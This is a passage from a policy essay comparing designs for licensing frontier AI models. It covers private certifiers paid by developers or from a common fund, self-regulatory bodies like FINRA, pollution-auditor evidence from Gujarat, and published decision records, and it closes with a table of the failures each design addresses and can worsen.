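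For AI, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill most firmly separates the job of setting the scope, which it leaves to Congress, while the June 2026 order leaves that job to the NSA. Testing and deciding are harder to separate inside the federal government after *Slaughter*, since the officials in charge of them now answer to the same president. Moving the test from the Commerce Department to the Energy Department would probably catch more technical mistakes without much reducing pressure from the White House. To reduce that pressure, one of the jobs would have to go to a court, a state, a foreign institute or a private firm.

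Each handover takes time, and each institution can blame another for a bad result. A tester with no power to decide may also be ignored, as CAISI apparently was in June 2026.

### Private certifiers under public supervision

Licensed private firms could check AI models while the government checks the firms. No official would then rule on any particular model, which would make it harder to single out one developer for punishment. California took up the idea in its 2026 legislation.

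SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, began in 2025 as a plan for "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", private bodies that the attorney general would designate to certify AI systems. Certification was voluntary, but the original version made it attractive by giving certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries their systems caused. If insurers and large customers came to insist on certification, it would be a de facto licence run by private bodies. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as introduced, required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would list them publicly and take complaints about them.

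The securities industry uses a stronger version, the self-regulatory organisation. Nearly every American firm that trades securities for the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules, inspects its members and can expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve most of its rules and can review its penalties. Staff drawn from the industry know the business well, and members pay the costs. But established firms may write rules that burden newcomers, and a frontier AI version would have so few members that each would be helping to regulate its closest rivals.

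In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because the Constitution does not let a private body use government power without supervision. A private AI certifier with the final say over a release would face the same objection.

The evidence on who pays certifiers is unusually good. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for particles when 59% actually were. In a two-year experiment, they randomly assigned some auditors to plants, paid them from a common fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once,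 so it is unclear which mattered most.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose something similar for AI. Laboratories would contribute to a pooled fund run by an independent body, and supervisors inside each laboratory could stop a short published list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of capability. The arrangement would begin by contract, with a law to follow. As a precedent, they cite the New York clearing house, which examined and sometimes expelled its member banks before the United States had a central bank. As a warning, they cite the Boeing 737 MAX, for which the regulator let Boeing check much of its own work, and two crashes killed 346 people.

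Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act would both let developers hire their own checkers, and the Gujarat results suggest that this is the weakest feature of both designs. Assigning checkers at random would fix it only if there were several competent firms. Few organisations can test a frontier model today, and some of them want to work for the developers later.

### Published reasons, and what to count

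Publishing decisions makes the other designs easier to enforce. Judge Korman could compare Sebelius's reasons with the scientists' because both were in the record. Nobody outside the government can do the same for American frontier models, because the framework for them is secret.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every consequential decision recorded before anyone acts on it. The public would see a summary of who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The evidence and the challengers' names would stay with the supervisor, so that a junior employee could object safely. Officials could classify a record's contents but not its existence. That rule would suit the private letters that the Commerce Department uses for export controls.

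They also argue that the number of stops doesn't show how well a supervisor is doing, because frequent stops may mean that the supervisor is vigilant or that developers keep sending it careless work. They consider it most informative to count the decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone had to stop anything. This is close to the surveillance court's count of substantive changes and has the same weakness, because somebody has to judge which changes count.

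Once such a number mattered, both sides could inflate it. A developer could include a feature it was willing to drop, and the licensing body could claim credit for removing it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also ask for a stop that somebody has used or tested under observation, because counting changes would not show the public whether the body can refuse at all. They point to Switzerland's financial regulator, which used many of its powers on Credit Suisse for years but not the strongest before the bank collapsed in 2023. Their proposals draw on fifty older mechanisms, from bank supervision to football refereeing, and the researchers acknowledge that the underlying theory does not establish that the proposals would work for AI.

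Publishing outcomes can distort decisions too. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing the death rates of heart surgeons' patients in the early 1990s. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that surgeons then operated on healthier patients, and that the sickest did worse. An AI licensing body judged on the harm done by models it approved could protect its record by refusing anything unusual. Publishing detailed reasons for its decisions could also reveal trade secrets or show attackers where a model is weak.

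The table sets out which failure each design addresses and which it can make worse.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Failure it can worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Commission with protected members | Dismissal of officials who resist political pressure | Drift that elected officials can't correct; now unavailable to most federal agencies |
| Published staff recommendation, with written reasons for any override | Political decisions presented as scientific ones | Excessive caution by staff |
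| Deadline for a decision | Refusal by delay | Rushed approvals and loss of experienced staff |
| Approval if the deadline passes | Delay that leaves the applicant without an answer | Approval without evidence; favours granted by inaction |
| Expiry date | Remit growth that nobody votes on | Sudden loss of useful powers; industry leverage at renewal |
| Scope set by the legislature | A body widening its own mandate | Thresholds that go out of date |
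| Separate tester and decision-maker | Evidence shaped to suit a decision | Slow reviews and divided responsibility |
| Private certifiers hired by developers | Officials singling out a company | Lenient certificates |
| Private certifiers paid from a common fund | Lenient certificates | Dependence on a few firms that can do the work |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Officials who don't understand the industry | Rules that favour established members |
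| Published reasons and outcomes | Secret standards and hidden favouritism | Decisions made to improve the statistics |
| Hearings open to rivals | Applicants' one-sided evidence | Competitors blocking newcomers |
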